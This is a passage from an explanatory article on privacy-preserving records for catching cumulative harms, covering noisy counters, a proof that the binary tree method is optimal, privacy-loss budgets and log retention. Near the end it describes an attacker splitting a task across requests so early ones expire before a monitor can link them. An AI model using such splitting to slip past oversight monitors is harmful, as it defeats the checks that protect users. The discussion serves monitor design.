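Suppose health officials allow the clinic 50,000 courses of antibiotics over the million calls. The agent could stop recommending them, and pass such cases to a doctor, when the published count reaches 49,600. It would then exceed the limit only if the count was more than 400 too low when the true total reached 50,000. An error that large is about three standard deviations, so it would happen at most about once in 500 runs. The agent would usually stop several hundred courses early, or roughly 1% of the limit.

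The same count is useless for a limit of 100 courses, because an error of 133 is larger than the limit. It also can't enforce a limit that must hold in every run, because Laplace noise is occasionally very large.

Large individual amounts cause a similar problem. If a single refund can change the shop's total by $50, the noise has to be 50 times as large. For up to 2,048 refunds a month, its standard deviation would be about $2,800. To be as safe as the clinic, the shop would have to stop at about $36,600 instead of $45,000. An ordinary month's refunds already come to $36,000, so the shop would often get false alarms.

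The shop doesn't need a noisy count, though, because it has no reason to publish its total. Its payment software can keep the exact total and show the assistant only whether the next refund may go ahead. The clinic could likewise enforce its limit with an exact count that nobody else sees, and publish a noisy one. A total needs noise when people can watch it change but shouldn't learn about individuals.

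A private count is designed to hide facts about individuals, so it can't show that one caller has had antibiotics five times. The calculation also assumes that each person appears once. If Maria calls ten times, the guarantee for all her calls together weakens from an ε of 1 to an ε of 10, which allows her calls to make a result about 22,000 times as likely. The clinic could add ten times as much noise. It could instead count only each person's first call, but to recognise repeat callers it would have to keep the identifying record that the counter was meant to replace.

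### Why a much better method is impossible

Researchers introduced the binary tree method in 2010, and for years nobody knew whether another method could make the error grow more slowly as the series gets longer. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, July 2026) proved that no method can.

They measured the largest error anywhere in the series, averaged over the random noise, which is a stricter test than the error at a single step. With the binary tree method, this error grows in proportion to (log n)² / ε, where n is the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles log n, so the error roughly quadruples. The best earlier proof had shown only that any method's error must grow at least as fast as log n, so a method whose error would only double was still possible.

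The proof arranges the noise itself in a binary tree. If the noise at the branches were too small, an attacker could use the published counts to search down the tree for the place where two versions of the data differ, and would find it more often than the privacy guarantee permits. Some branches must therefore have a lot of noise, and this noise adds up along a path through the tree.

The result holds even if the program sees the whole series before it publishes anything, so the difficulty comes from publishing every running total rather than from publishing them as the calls arrive. A clinic that publishes only once a month can avoid much of this difficulty. The proof doesn't rule out constant-factor improvements, such as Andersson and Pagh's.

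Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that under a looser privacy guarantee, which allows a small extra chance of a leak, the error must grow at least as fast as (log n)^1.5. The binary tree method achieves that rate. Bairaktari and colleagues mention separate work on counts that give older events less weight, which would suit harms that fade over time, such as felling trees in a forest that regrows.

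### Privacy loss adds up too

Loss of privacy is itself a cumulative harm. Suppose the clinic's callers have all rung, and it tells anyone who asks how many got antibiotics, adding fresh noise each time with an ε of 0.1. A single answer has a standard deviation of about 14 and reveals almost nothing about Maria. But the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.14, so rounding that last average would almost always give the exact figure. Someone who did this for all callers, and then for all callers except Maria, could subtract the second total from the first to learn whether she got antibiotics.

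The losses add up because the changes in probability multiply. If one answer can make a result e^0.1 times as likely, two such answers can make it e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2 times as likely. A hundred such answers therefore have a total ε of 10. More careful accounting gives a smaller total when there are many queries, but the total still grows.

The usual remedy is a privacy-loss budget. The clinic decides in advance on a total ε for the data, say 1, and subtracts the ε of each answer. After ten answers at 0.1 each, it gives no more. The remaining budget in a constrained decision process is calculated the same way, and the clinic has to store only one number. If the clinic fixes the ε of each query without looking at the data, that number reveals nothing about any caller.

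People who might cooperate have to share one privacy budget, as copies of an agent do, because otherwise two researchers with a budget of 1 each could pool their answers and bring the loss to 2. If the clinic renews a budget of 1 every year but keeps using the same callers' data, the loss can reach 10 after ten years.

The clinic can conserve its privacy budget by publishing an answer once and letting everyone reuse it, because reading the same noisy figure again reveals nothing new. The binary tree method does something similar on a large scale, adding noise to about two million block counts. Each caller is in only 21 of them, so the total privacy loss is an ε of 1.

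### Comparing the records

The smallest useful record depends on the harm. In this table, a flag is a single yes-or-no entry, such as whether an agent has read a confidential file during its current task:

| Record | What it can catch | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter | A total that passes a limit | Who was involved, and harmful combinations | One entry, to someone who sees the total before and after |
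| Noisy counter | A large total across many people | Small limits, and one person's repeated acts | Very little about any one entry |
| Flag | A combination that someone has foreseen | Combinations nobody thought of | That an event of that kind happened |
| Log that expires after 30 days | Patterns and combinations within 30 days | Anything slower | A month of people's dealings |
| Full log | Whatever someone later thinks to look for | Effects that nobody recorded | Everything, including facts that become sensitive later |

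The cumulative sum test for false refund claims needs only one number from day to day, so the shop can detect a slow loss without keeping any customer's details. The shop needs the log only after the test raises an alarm, to find out which claims were false.

The shop can also use this to choose how long to keep its log. The test takes 84 days on average to catch false claims of $50 a day. If entries expire after 30 days, the log will hold about $1,500 of false claims when the test catches them. That may be enough to identify the people making them, but the evidence for the other $2,700 will be gone. If the shop wants to recover that money too, it has a reason to keep entries for three or four months, though not for ten years.

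Some patterns are too slow to show up in a short log. A customer who makes one false claim every 40 days makes nine a year, but a 30-day log never contains two of them. The shop could keep a count of each customer's refunds for a year and delete the complaints themselves after a month. The count is still personal data, but a count of nine refunds reveals much less about a customer than nine messages about when they were at home and why the parcel mattered.

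Harmful combinations are the hardest case because nobody knows in advance which entries will matter. An attacker who splits a task across several requests can wait for the early ones to expire before sending the rest. Keeping every request longer would expose more of every user's data, though most users have done nothing wrong. It seems better to let ordinary requests expire quickly and keep only the few that looked most suspicious when they arrived, as Brown and colleagues' monitor for individual users does.
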